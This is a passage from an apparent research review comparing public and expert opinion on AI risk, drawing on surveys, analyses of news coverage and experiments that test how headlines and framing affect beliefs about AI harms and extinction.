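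AI is new, hard to observe and, to many people, out of control, so Slovic's account predicts that the public will be more worried about it than experts are. Some of Pew's survey results fit this prediction. The public was more likely than experts to think that AI will probably think on its own within 20 years (40% compared with 25%), and to feel that they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives (59% compared with 46%). Wiblin's summary of an interview about the surveys with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, attributes public anxiety to fears that AI will erode basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it.

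Other results fit the theory less well. The largest gap in concern is about job loss, which kills nobody directly and is one of the most familiar harms of new technology. Biased decisions are unfair and hard to observe, yet the public and experts are equally worried about them. If job loss is counted as a dreaded hazard on the grounds that losing a job to a machine feels uncontrollable and unfair, it is hard to see which results would count against the theory. Pew didn't ask people to rate AI's harms for dread and familiarity. If researchers did, they could check whether the public's worry exceeds the experts' most on the harms rated most dreaded and least familiar.

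The other half of Slovic's contrast, that experts' risk judgments follow death counts, fits AI poorly. Experts on AI catastrophe have no records of injuries and deaths to consult, as experts on X-rays do, so their judgments may depend on what they find easy to imagine. Slovic's expert group also had only 15 people.

### Interests and values

In Pew's survey, 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. People who feel safe may worry less about other people's jobs. But money is probably not the main reason for experts' optimism, because those who work for companies were only somewhat more positive than those at universities. AI's impact on the country was expected to be positive by 63% of experts at companies and 55% at universities, both far above the public's 17%. Half of the experts also expected fewer jobs for software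 engineers, a field close to their own.

Self-interest may matter more when the question is about the companies themselves. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at companies. Experts at companies may be protecting their employers, or they may have seen safety work that outsiders haven't.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), a small, mostly European survey, found a similar pattern on copyright. It compared 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with 212 members of the public. Among the AI professionals, 31% thought companies should be allowed to train AI on copyrighted material without the owners' consent, compared with 4% of the public. Although free training data makes the professionals' work easier, 64% of them were opposed, as were 90% of the public.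 Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and a site where users swap surveys, so the exact percentages may not hold for either group.

Values explain at least one gap better than interests do. The public was much more likely than experts to be highly concerned that AI will lead to less connection between people, yet their forecasts about relationships were nearly the same. In Pew's survey, 47% of the public and 43% of experts expected AI to affect relationships negatively, and in LEAP about two-thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming them. Since the two groups expect similar outcomes but the public is more worried, they probably disagree about how much those outcomes matter. Telling the public what experts predict would do little to close a gap of this kind.

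### Men, women and graduates

Experts in Pew's survey were more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive impact on the country, among both men (63% and 22%) and women (36% and 12%). About three-quarters of the experts were men, who were far more positive than the women. If half the experts had been women, the figure for all experts would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still almost three times the public's 17%.

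The shortage of women among the experts also can't explain the gap on job loss, because male and female experts were about equally worried about it. But experts and the public matched at 55% on bias partly because most of the experts who answered were men. Female experts were far more worried about biased decisions than male experts, so a sample with equal numbers of men and women would have been more worried than the public.

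Most AI researchers are men, so a mostly male sample may describe the profession accurately. But to find out how expertise affects people's beliefs, researchers should compare the experts with members of the public who are otherwise like them. Like other surveys of AI researchers, Pew's expert survey also had a low response rate, at 12%.

Education may matter even more than gender. Of the experts, 86% had a postgraduate education, and YouGov found in 2026 that graduates were considerably more likely than other Americans to expect positive effects from AI. Pew compared the experts with all adults, so some of the difference that seems to come from knowing about AI may come from having gone to graduate school.

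## When the news or expert opinion changes, does public opinion follow?

The best evidence on whether public opinion follows experts or the news comes from questions that pollsters have repeated, because a comparison at a single moment, like Pew's, can't show whether one follows the other. Americans' worry about AI jumped in 2023, when AI became a major news story. Since then, worry has gone up and down while coverage of AI risk has kept growing. When experts raised their expectations of AI between 2025 and 2026, public opinion barely changed.

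### What the news contains

News about AI risk has grown substantially over the past decade. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for those with at least one term from a list about AI and at least one from a list about risk. Such articles made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025, with especially fast growth after 2022. Some are probably not about AI risk, since four of the 18 topics Shen sorted them into had no clear AI-risk content. Part of the growth must also come from the newspaper mentioning AI more often. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also found an overall rise in media reports of AI incidents between January 2020 and August 2026.

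Few of these stories are about catastrophe. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize and categorize the harms in each article. About 38% of the articles reported a harm. Of those, 25% covered economic risks such as job loss, 13% covered discrimination and bias, and 7% covered existential risks, including losing control of AI. Existential risks therefore appeared in only about 3% of all the articles.

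These shares are approximate. GPT-4o put about one in seven of the 1,060 harms that the researchers had labeled by hand into a clearly wrong category. The researchers could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had found, largely because of paywalls.

Jobs rank first, bias second and extinction last in both this news sample and American polls. Agenda-setting theory predicts such a match, but three items would line up by chance one time in six. Adding deception and privacy weakens the match. Allaham and colleagues found more articles about economic risks than about either deception or privacy, while more Americans are very concerned about deepfakes and lost privacy than about jobs.

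Coverage became more alarming after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two annotators read 400 sentences that involved danger, half from before the release and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. The increase seems to have come mainly from stories about particular abuses, such as fraud. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) likewise found that articles about short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, increased more than articles about long-term ones. Most of the Swedish articles made no central argument about risk.

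North American journalists may write negatively about AI mainly because they write negatively about most subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two AI models to analyze 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But they also analyzed 4,000 articles from the same search that weren't mainly about AI, and 41% of the North American ones were negative, a higher share than for the articles about AI.

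North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message, such as a warning about risk or greed. The gap shrank to five points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was. That adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since an article about a real danger is negative partly because of the danger. Still, an American reader who finds AI news alarming may be reacting to the habits of American journalism as much as to AI itself.

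*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) also found a cautious tone in three leading American dailies, which covered everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

### Who speaks, and whether readers see experts disagree

Scientists supply only a small share of the interpretations of AI in newspapers. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker had 11 trained coders read articles from eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers, published in the two years before ChatGPT's release. Of these articles, 1,588 offered an interpretation of AI. Journalists supplied 63% of the interpretations, business figures 13%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3%.

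These results depend on the method. When the team used software to find the people and organizations that were the subjects of sentences, politicians came first with 33% and journalists fell to 15%. The hand count is more believable because the software couldn't distinguish politicians who gave an opinion from those who merely appeared in the story.

It is harder to say whether readers learn how much experts disagree. A direct test would count how many articles about AI catastrophe give the range of experts' estimates. Existing studies come closer to counting the sides in the debate. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study that proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks, and effective accelerationism, the view that technological progress should speed up. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes a study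 of three newspapers, which found that they portrayed AI as a power struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and often compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change.

So journalists don't reduce everything to two sides, but a reader can follow a story with four sides without learning how widely experts' estimates differ or that many researchers worry about both catastrophe and immediate harms.

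### Worry since 2021

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Its report *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) gives the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
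|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and older | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern about AI rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between 2022 and 2023. Among all adults, it rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52%, according to America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*. During those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, technology leaders called for a pause, and AI scientists signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Journalists covered all of these events, so almost any theory of what changes public opinion could explain the rise.

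From 2022 to 2023, concern rose by 16 points among Americans who were very familiar with AI and by 19 points among those who were slightly familiar. If hearing about AI made people worry, concern might have risen most among those who knew it best. The comparison isn't decisive, because some people who were slightly familiar with AI in 2022 may have counted as very familiar a year later.

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. An increase in AI news can't explain both changes unless the two groups see different news or react to it differently. Younger adults may have more reason to worry about starting a career, and they were the most pessimistic about employment in Annenberg's survey.

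Responses to YouGov's question about extinction show a different pattern. YouGov first asked it in April 2023, shortly after the call for a pause (YouGov, 2023), and has repeated it several times since. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 poll that used the same wording, and YouGov (2025) reports two results from 2025.

| Date | Source | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
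|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | YouGov | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | YouGov | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | MarketingProfs | 36% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | YouGov | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | YouGov | 45% |

Concern about extinction fell ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, while news about AI risk was growing. That fall is too large to be chance, but the six-point rise in the spring of 2025 is close to the limit of what chance could produce.

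That counts against the idea that more risk coverage automatically means more fear of extinction. Stories about extinction could still influence that fear, because most risk coverage is about other harms. Those stories may have peaked in 2023 and then become rarer, and a monthly count would help to settle this. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. This suggests either that following the subject closely doesn't reassure people or that worried people follow it more closely.

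British opinion also moved in 2023. After six years of tracking, YouGov (2023) found a ten-point increase in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. The survey followed the expert statement on extinction and the headlines about it.

Workers' fears for their own jobs have been much steadier. In July 2023, 35% of American workers were concerned that they could lose their job or have their hours reduced because of AI. The figure was 35% in March 2024, 34% that August, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in the spring of 2026. By contrast, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% to 47% in the six months from December 2024.

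People may judge AI's effect on their own jobs by what happens at work, where most have seen no losses to AI, and its effect on society by what they read. But the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in spring 2026. Neither experience at work nor the growth in news coverage explains that swing very well. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) warns that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods are rare, so a few unusual survey results can distort the apparent trend.

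### Experts raised their expectations, and the public barely did

LEAP tracks both experts and the public over the same months. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, and it repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists used forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each panelist gave a probability for every level, and the institute used these to calculate an expected level.

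| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public moved in the same direction as the experts but only about a third as far, so the gap between the two groups grew from 0.68 to 0.81. In 2025, the most common view among superforecasters was that AI would be "the technology of the decade", like credit cards, but by 2026 it was that AI would be "the technology of the century", like electricity.

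This is only weak evidence that the public doesn't track experts, because people can follow a change in expert opinion only if they hear about it. LEAP's experts gave their new forecasts in a survey, so the public could have learned of the change only indirectly, for example if some of the same experts sounded more impressed in interviews. All three groups had also lived through the same nine months of new AI models, and each may have reacted to the models rather than to the other groups. Superforecasters moved furthest, perhaps because they habitually revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives.

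The scale also measures how much people think AI will matter, not how dangerous they think it will be, and someone who expects AI to be as important as agriculture might be delighted. LEAP's experts think catastrophe is more likely if AI progresses rapidly, so higher expectations could bring more worry, but we can't tell from these answers whether they did. YouGov's question about extinction does give a similar picture of the public over roughly the same period, with concern at 43% in June 2025 and 45% the next spring.

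### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026. On the evening of September 8, *The Wall Street Journal* reported his fear that self-improving AI systems could get out of control and destroy humanity. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, noted that people inside and outside the industry had already raised similar concerns.

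Some of Coxon's colleagues then said publicly that they shared his fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on scalable oversight, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's leaders had given their own warnings only days before.

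Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just discovered that AI researchers calculate the odds of human extinction. It gave those odds as "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". The typical AI researcher puts them at 5%, so readers who relied on the article's figures to judge expert opinion would have learned what the more worried experts think.

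If the warnings changed public opinion, answers to the same question should shift from one poll to the next. The Quinnipiac University Poll released on September 30 found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac describes this as "little changed" since its March poll.

So the warnings apparently had little effect on how people see AI in their own lives, but they could still have affected fears of extinction. A woman who uses a chatbot to plan meals might read about Coxon, start to worry about her grandchildren's future, and still give Quinnipiac the same answer about AI in her own life as she did in March. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned about human survival, but without an earlier result for the same question, we can't tell whether that concern has changed.

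YouGov did find a large change in concern about extinction, but over a longer period and only among liberals. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The rise among liberals could have happened mostly in September or gradually over the three years. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain as well, after a week of warnings.

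Americans were already turning against part of the AI industry before Coxon resigned. According to Fortune (2026), three organizations that track opinion on data centers, the buildings that house AI's computers, found that public opinion became mostly negative in February and March 2026. When the prominent researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, pollsters and researchers were hardly tracking opposition to data centers, and much of the public saw the company's troubles as an internal matter. Coxon's warning may have spread so widely partly because more people were ready to believe it. If so, public opinion was influencing the news as well as being influenced by it.

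Even perfect polls from the days before and after September 8 couldn't show whether the public was following the media or experts, because the news was an expert's warning. If one person became more worried that week because someone who builds these systems was frightened enough to quit, and another because they saw the story everywhere, a pollster would record the same answer from both.

We also don't know whether expert opinion changed that month. Hubinger stated a view that he may have held for years, and nobody surveyed a broad panel of experts just before and after Coxon's post. If experts' views stayed the same while public worry rose, the coverage must have made a difference, but possibly by telling people for the first time what some experts already thought. LEAP's nine months come closer to separating the influence of expert opinion from that of news coverage, because experts changed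 their forecasts in a survey that few people would have read about, and public opinion hardly changed. Otherwise, researchers have to control what people read, as they do in experiments with headlines.

### Party cues

Only liberals became more worried about extinction from AI, even though conservatives saw the same advances and could hear the same warnings. Party cues, from politicians or sympathetic media, could explain the difference.

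Voters had partisan signals about AI. President Donald Trump rescinded an executive order on AI signed by Joe Biden, which gave voters an easy way to connect AI policy with party. After Coxon resigned, The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, published an article arguing that only a few people gain from "AI hysteria". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 18–21 poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

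But Democrats were already nine points more concerned than Republicans in February and March, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race. An argument in a conservative outlet in September can't explain that earlier gap.

The news conservatives read until late 2024 should also have made them more worried about extinction. In the 27-country sample, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about harms and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets'. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines 7,893 articles from 69 American news sites in more detail. In articles about the safety of AI systems, right-leaning sites concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning sites concentrated on systems that don't work reliably.

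Conservatives' fear of extinction didn't grow, although it should have if readers simply absorbed what their side's outlets emphasized. Either readers don't respond that way, or the outlets changed their emphasis after October 2024, when the data end. Right-leaning sites supplied only about 6% of the American articles, so the comparison is based on a few hundred stories.

The study shows more clearly that outlets can give the same risk different meanings. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of articles from right-leaning sites and 25% from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning sites complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that an image generator had portrayed America's founders as people of color. Left-leaning sites reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial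 recognition error. Readers of both kinds of site could come away believing that AI is biased but wanting opposite remedies.

Party cues also don't explain the trend well. If Republican leaders were persuading conservatives not to worry, concern among conservatives should have fallen, but it barely changed. Perhaps alarming news raised everyone's concern and party cues lowered it again among conservatives, but the two effects would have to be almost equal. Alternatively, liberals may have become more worried because they distrust a president who repealed Biden's order. That would still be a party cue, but it would have affected his opponents rather than his supporters.

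Clearer Thinking found no significant link between politics and overall concern about AI, but it measured concern by averaging 16 worries, which could have hidden a political split over extinction alone.

YouGov's figures imply a 20-point change in the gap between liberals and conservatives, and age probably explains little of it. Changes in other groups, such as young adults, could make it look as if politics mattered, because young adults have become more worried about AI and tend to be more liberal. But if 30% of liberals and 15% of conservatives are under 30, and concern about extinction rose by 13 points among the young, as Pew's broader measure has since 2023, and not at all among anyone else, the gap would grow by only about two points.

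Differences in values are harder to rule out. Liberals may object more to the wealth and power of AI companies and become more alarmed as those companies grow, even without cues from politicians. If party cues are the main cause, the split should have opened after the parties' leaders took different positions, and it should be widest among people who follow politics closely. Pollsters could check both predictions by publishing the results of each wave of the extinction question by ideology and by attention to political news.

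## Do news headlines and frames change beliefs about AI risk?

People who have just read alarming headlines or articles rate AI as more dangerous. The increase ranges from barely detectable to about an eighth of the answer scale. The only researchers cited here who followed up, about two months later, found no remaining effect. It has proved harder to change what people are willing to do than what they believe.

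### Headlines about existential risk

Hoes and Gilardi ran their three headline experiments between February and June 2024 to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines, and each of the other groups saw five headlines on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not style.

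The two researchers registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look statistically significant by luck even if the headlines did nothing, so they adjusted their p-values. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.) The table compares people who saw the existential-risk headlines with the control group.

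| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Share of the scale's range | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 7% | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 6% | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 3% | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 5% | Below 0.01 |
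| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 3% | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 2% | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 4% | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 1% | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | −5% | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 1% | 0.67 |

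The first two rows are good evidence that headlines can change a belief about catastrophe. A difference of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step on the five-point scale and the rest not changing. On the ten-point scale, the effect was about half as large relative to the range and could be due to chance.

Hoes and Gilardi write in their abstract that the headlines "increase concerns for catastrophic risks", but the effects they report for existential risk are all on beliefs about what AI could do, not about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone can think AI is capable of ending humanity and still think it won't happen because governments will prevent it.

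Only one of the lower rows of the table is negative, though they should all be negative if existential-risk headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just misses significance after adjustment. The larger third study found a small difference in the opposite direction. Judging by its unadjusted p-values, its results are hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. In the first study, reading about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm.

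So the distraction claim looks wrong about individual readers' opinions. But separate rating scales let people give every risk a high score, while critics worry about attention, which is limited. A reader could rate bias and extinction equally high and then click only on stories about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. Critics also fear that governments and funders will neglect present harms, and the public's ratings can't settle that.

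People in every group, including those who had just read about existential threats, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because it is hard to think of an immediate harm as bad as the end of humanity. Some participants may have used the impact scale to show how seriously they take a subject rather than how bad the outcome would be.

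### Wording or substance?

Those headlines differed in substance as well as wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to changing the wording alone. They edited published articles about large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and recommendation systems (which choose what Netflix or Amazon shows people) into two versions each. One version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other states that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

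The humanlike wording made little or no difference. The 718 Americans who read one of these packets answered questions before and after reading it on 13 measures, such as whether people could lose control of AI and whether it would replace doctors and teachers. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well the answers fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the results for the two kinds of AI, the data favored no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

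Another 97 people read excerpts about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterward, they were less positive about AI's impact on society and less confident that safety testing works. The Bayes factors were 147,324 and 36.87, respectively, meaning the data were that many times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't.

Bayes factors measure the strength of evidence, but they can also be used to estimate roughly how large a change was. With 97 readers, a factor of 147,324 implies an average change of at least about half a standard deviation, which social scientists usually call a medium-sized effect. The standard deviation here measures how much the change varied between readers. The change on safety testing must have been at least about a quarter of a standard deviation.

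The evidence on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and they judged the effect of the danger text by comparing readers with their own earlier answers, not with a control group. People might have found the second set of questions harder to answer optimistically. The question about society was the same both times, so it doesn't have this problem.

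After people read the danger text, their views on whether AI will replace human workers stayed about the same. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though the text was mainly about catastrophe. Readers seem to have come away with a worse general impression of AI rather than a clearly stronger belief in one particular danger.

The contrast between the two parts of the experiment suggests that readers respond more to what a text claims than to whether it describes AI in human terms. This is some evidence against the fear that journalists can change public opinion through word choice alone. But Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up over years of reading that AI "thinks" and "decides", which a one-session experiment can't test.

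Telling people that AI has no mind may change beliefs about AI risk more than avoiding humanlike verbs does. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and isn't conscious. The institute, a think tank that advises nonprofits on communication, held interviews and focus groups in which people who had expected AI to take over seemed reassured by this definition. There was no control group, and some participants may have agreed with the text only to be polite.

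It isn't clear that the definition should reassure anyone. The argument from instrumental convergence, for example, doesn't require AI systems to be conscious. If the definition does reassure people, it changes their belief about catastrophe without addressing one of the main reasons experts give for worrying about one.

### From one sentence to a whole article

Longer texts seem to change opinion more. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), an early experiment, combined single sentences with pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no framing sentence, 59% among those who read that AI can improve lives, and 55% among those who read that it "could spell the end of humanity".

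In May 2024, a team at Georgia State University tested two mock news articles about AI, each a little over 400 words long. One predicted better diagnoses, safer streets and personalized teaching. The other was pessimistic about the same subjects, warning, for example, that students might no longer learn to write. Participants rated AI's future impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 to 7. Compared with a control group that read only a definition of AI, the optimistic article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the pessimistic one lowered it by 0.80, or 13% of the scale's range.

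The pessimistic article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the optimistic one had no clear effect on it. Readers of the pessimistic article became more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it. They also lost some trust in science generally, so a story about AI's dangers may affect trust in the scientists who warn about them.

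A 400-word article contains many arguments, and the Georgia State team couldn't tell which of them changed readers' beliefs. Readers may also have changed their beliefs because they learned something from the arguments, rather than because of the article's framing.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment Johanna Roniger ran for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read nothing or one of three articles about existential risk that differed in emotional tone. All three explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful version stopped there, the hopeful one emphasized promising ways to reduce the danger, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

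The fearful article raised estimates of existential risk the most. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of its readers chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing 1 was a third of the control group's. The mixed article had a smaller effect, and the hopeful one had the smallest.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be chance. Roniger found that people who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which may be why the hopeful article raised support about as much as the fearful one. The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

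Roniger concludes that fear was the main reason the fearful article raised people's estimates. This is harder to establish than the article's effect, because she randomly assigned articles, not emotions. People who already thought AI dangerous would probably have found the article more frightening, so fear and high estimates would occur together even if neither caused the other. She also used only one article for each tone. She writes that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and she is reluctant to base firm recommendations for communicators on the dissertation.

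### Frames about bias

Headlines about immediate risks usually mix bias with deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs, so their effects can't be attributed to bias alone. The FrameWorks Institute tested messages about bias separately in three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The experiments compared people who read a short message with a control group that read nothing. Some messages explained that biased data produce biased results. Others described AI as amplifying or echoing society's biases, or blamed the rich and powerful for controlling it.

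The messages made people somewhat more aware of bias. Compared with the control group, the message that AI "can amplify bias in society" lowered belief that AI is unbiased by about 4% and raised belief that biased AI causes harm by nearly 4%. The explanation about biased data lowered belief in AI's neutrality by about 3%. The message that AI echoes society's biases had little effect on the belief that biased generative AI causes harm, but the effect was 6.5% when the message added that AI also echoes the interests of powerful people.

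These figures probably overstate how well the messages work. FrameWorks tested 32 messages on several measures each, and the graphs it published are the ones that support its recommendations. With so many comparisons, some messages would appear to work by chance. The graphs also show effects on people's understanding of AI but not on their support for regulation, which FrameWorks also measured.

An average effect can also hide opposite reactions. Lima (2025) presented discriminatory algorithms as part of a wider pattern of social injustice. People from historically advantaged groups became more negative about the algorithms, while people from disadvantaged groups became more positive. The framing may have reminded disadvantaged groups how badly human decision-makers had treated them, making the algorithms look better by comparison. Simply explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions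 did not change people's views, although FrameWorks found that a similar explanation improved understanding. People can evidently accept that an algorithm inherits human bias without thinking worse of it.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) also found that the comparison with human decisions matters. In *The Managerial Effects*, they gave business decision-makers arguments used by campaigners for fair AI. Managers who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon AI and have people review cases by hand, even when the AI would have reduced racial and gender disparities. Arguments that compared the AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. A true statement about AI bias can therefore lead a company to make more biased decisions if the statement leaves out human bias.

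None of these experiments on bias shows whether reading about it changes how people think about catastrophe, or about jobs.

### Wanting action and taking it

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In October and early November 2024, participants read one of three invented statements by a politician, or none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote the technology.

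| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses in their reasons | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from the control group, in which 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about AI and automation.

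The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that politicians should act but did not make people more willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but only the other two statements did so. Mobilization fell mainly among people who previously had no clear view of how AI would affect jobs. Hearing a politician call the future uncertain, or promise that everything will be fine, may have given them a reason to wait.

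About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did. Participants could sign by following a link near the end of the survey to their chosen petition on Change.org, a public website. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment measures the statements' effect on intentions, not on signing.

Some of the effects may come from simply thinking about AI. All three statements slightly increased support for redistribution, such as a higher minimum wage or a universal income. The optimistic statement, which said AI will create jobs, shouldn't have had this effect. Hoes and Gilardi's control group likewise saw no headlines, so part of the difference they found could come from reading anything about AI. That can't explain why their headlines had clearer effects on beliefs about existential risk than on beliefs about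 immediate harms.

Campaigners have also tested which messages people find most compelling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is a study by people who work for organizations that want the public to demand safeguards on AI. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a list of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

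Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that jobs and children have the most potential to mobilize people, and that warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death and have no experience to relate them to. But they measured which messages people prefer, without a control group. Some message will always rank first by this method, even if none would get anyone to write to a politician. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement about jobs, one of the preferred themes, did not change people's willingness to sign. Roniger's fearful and hopeful articles about existential risk, which did poorly in the preference study, slightly increased people's intentions to read more about AI risk and to talk about it.

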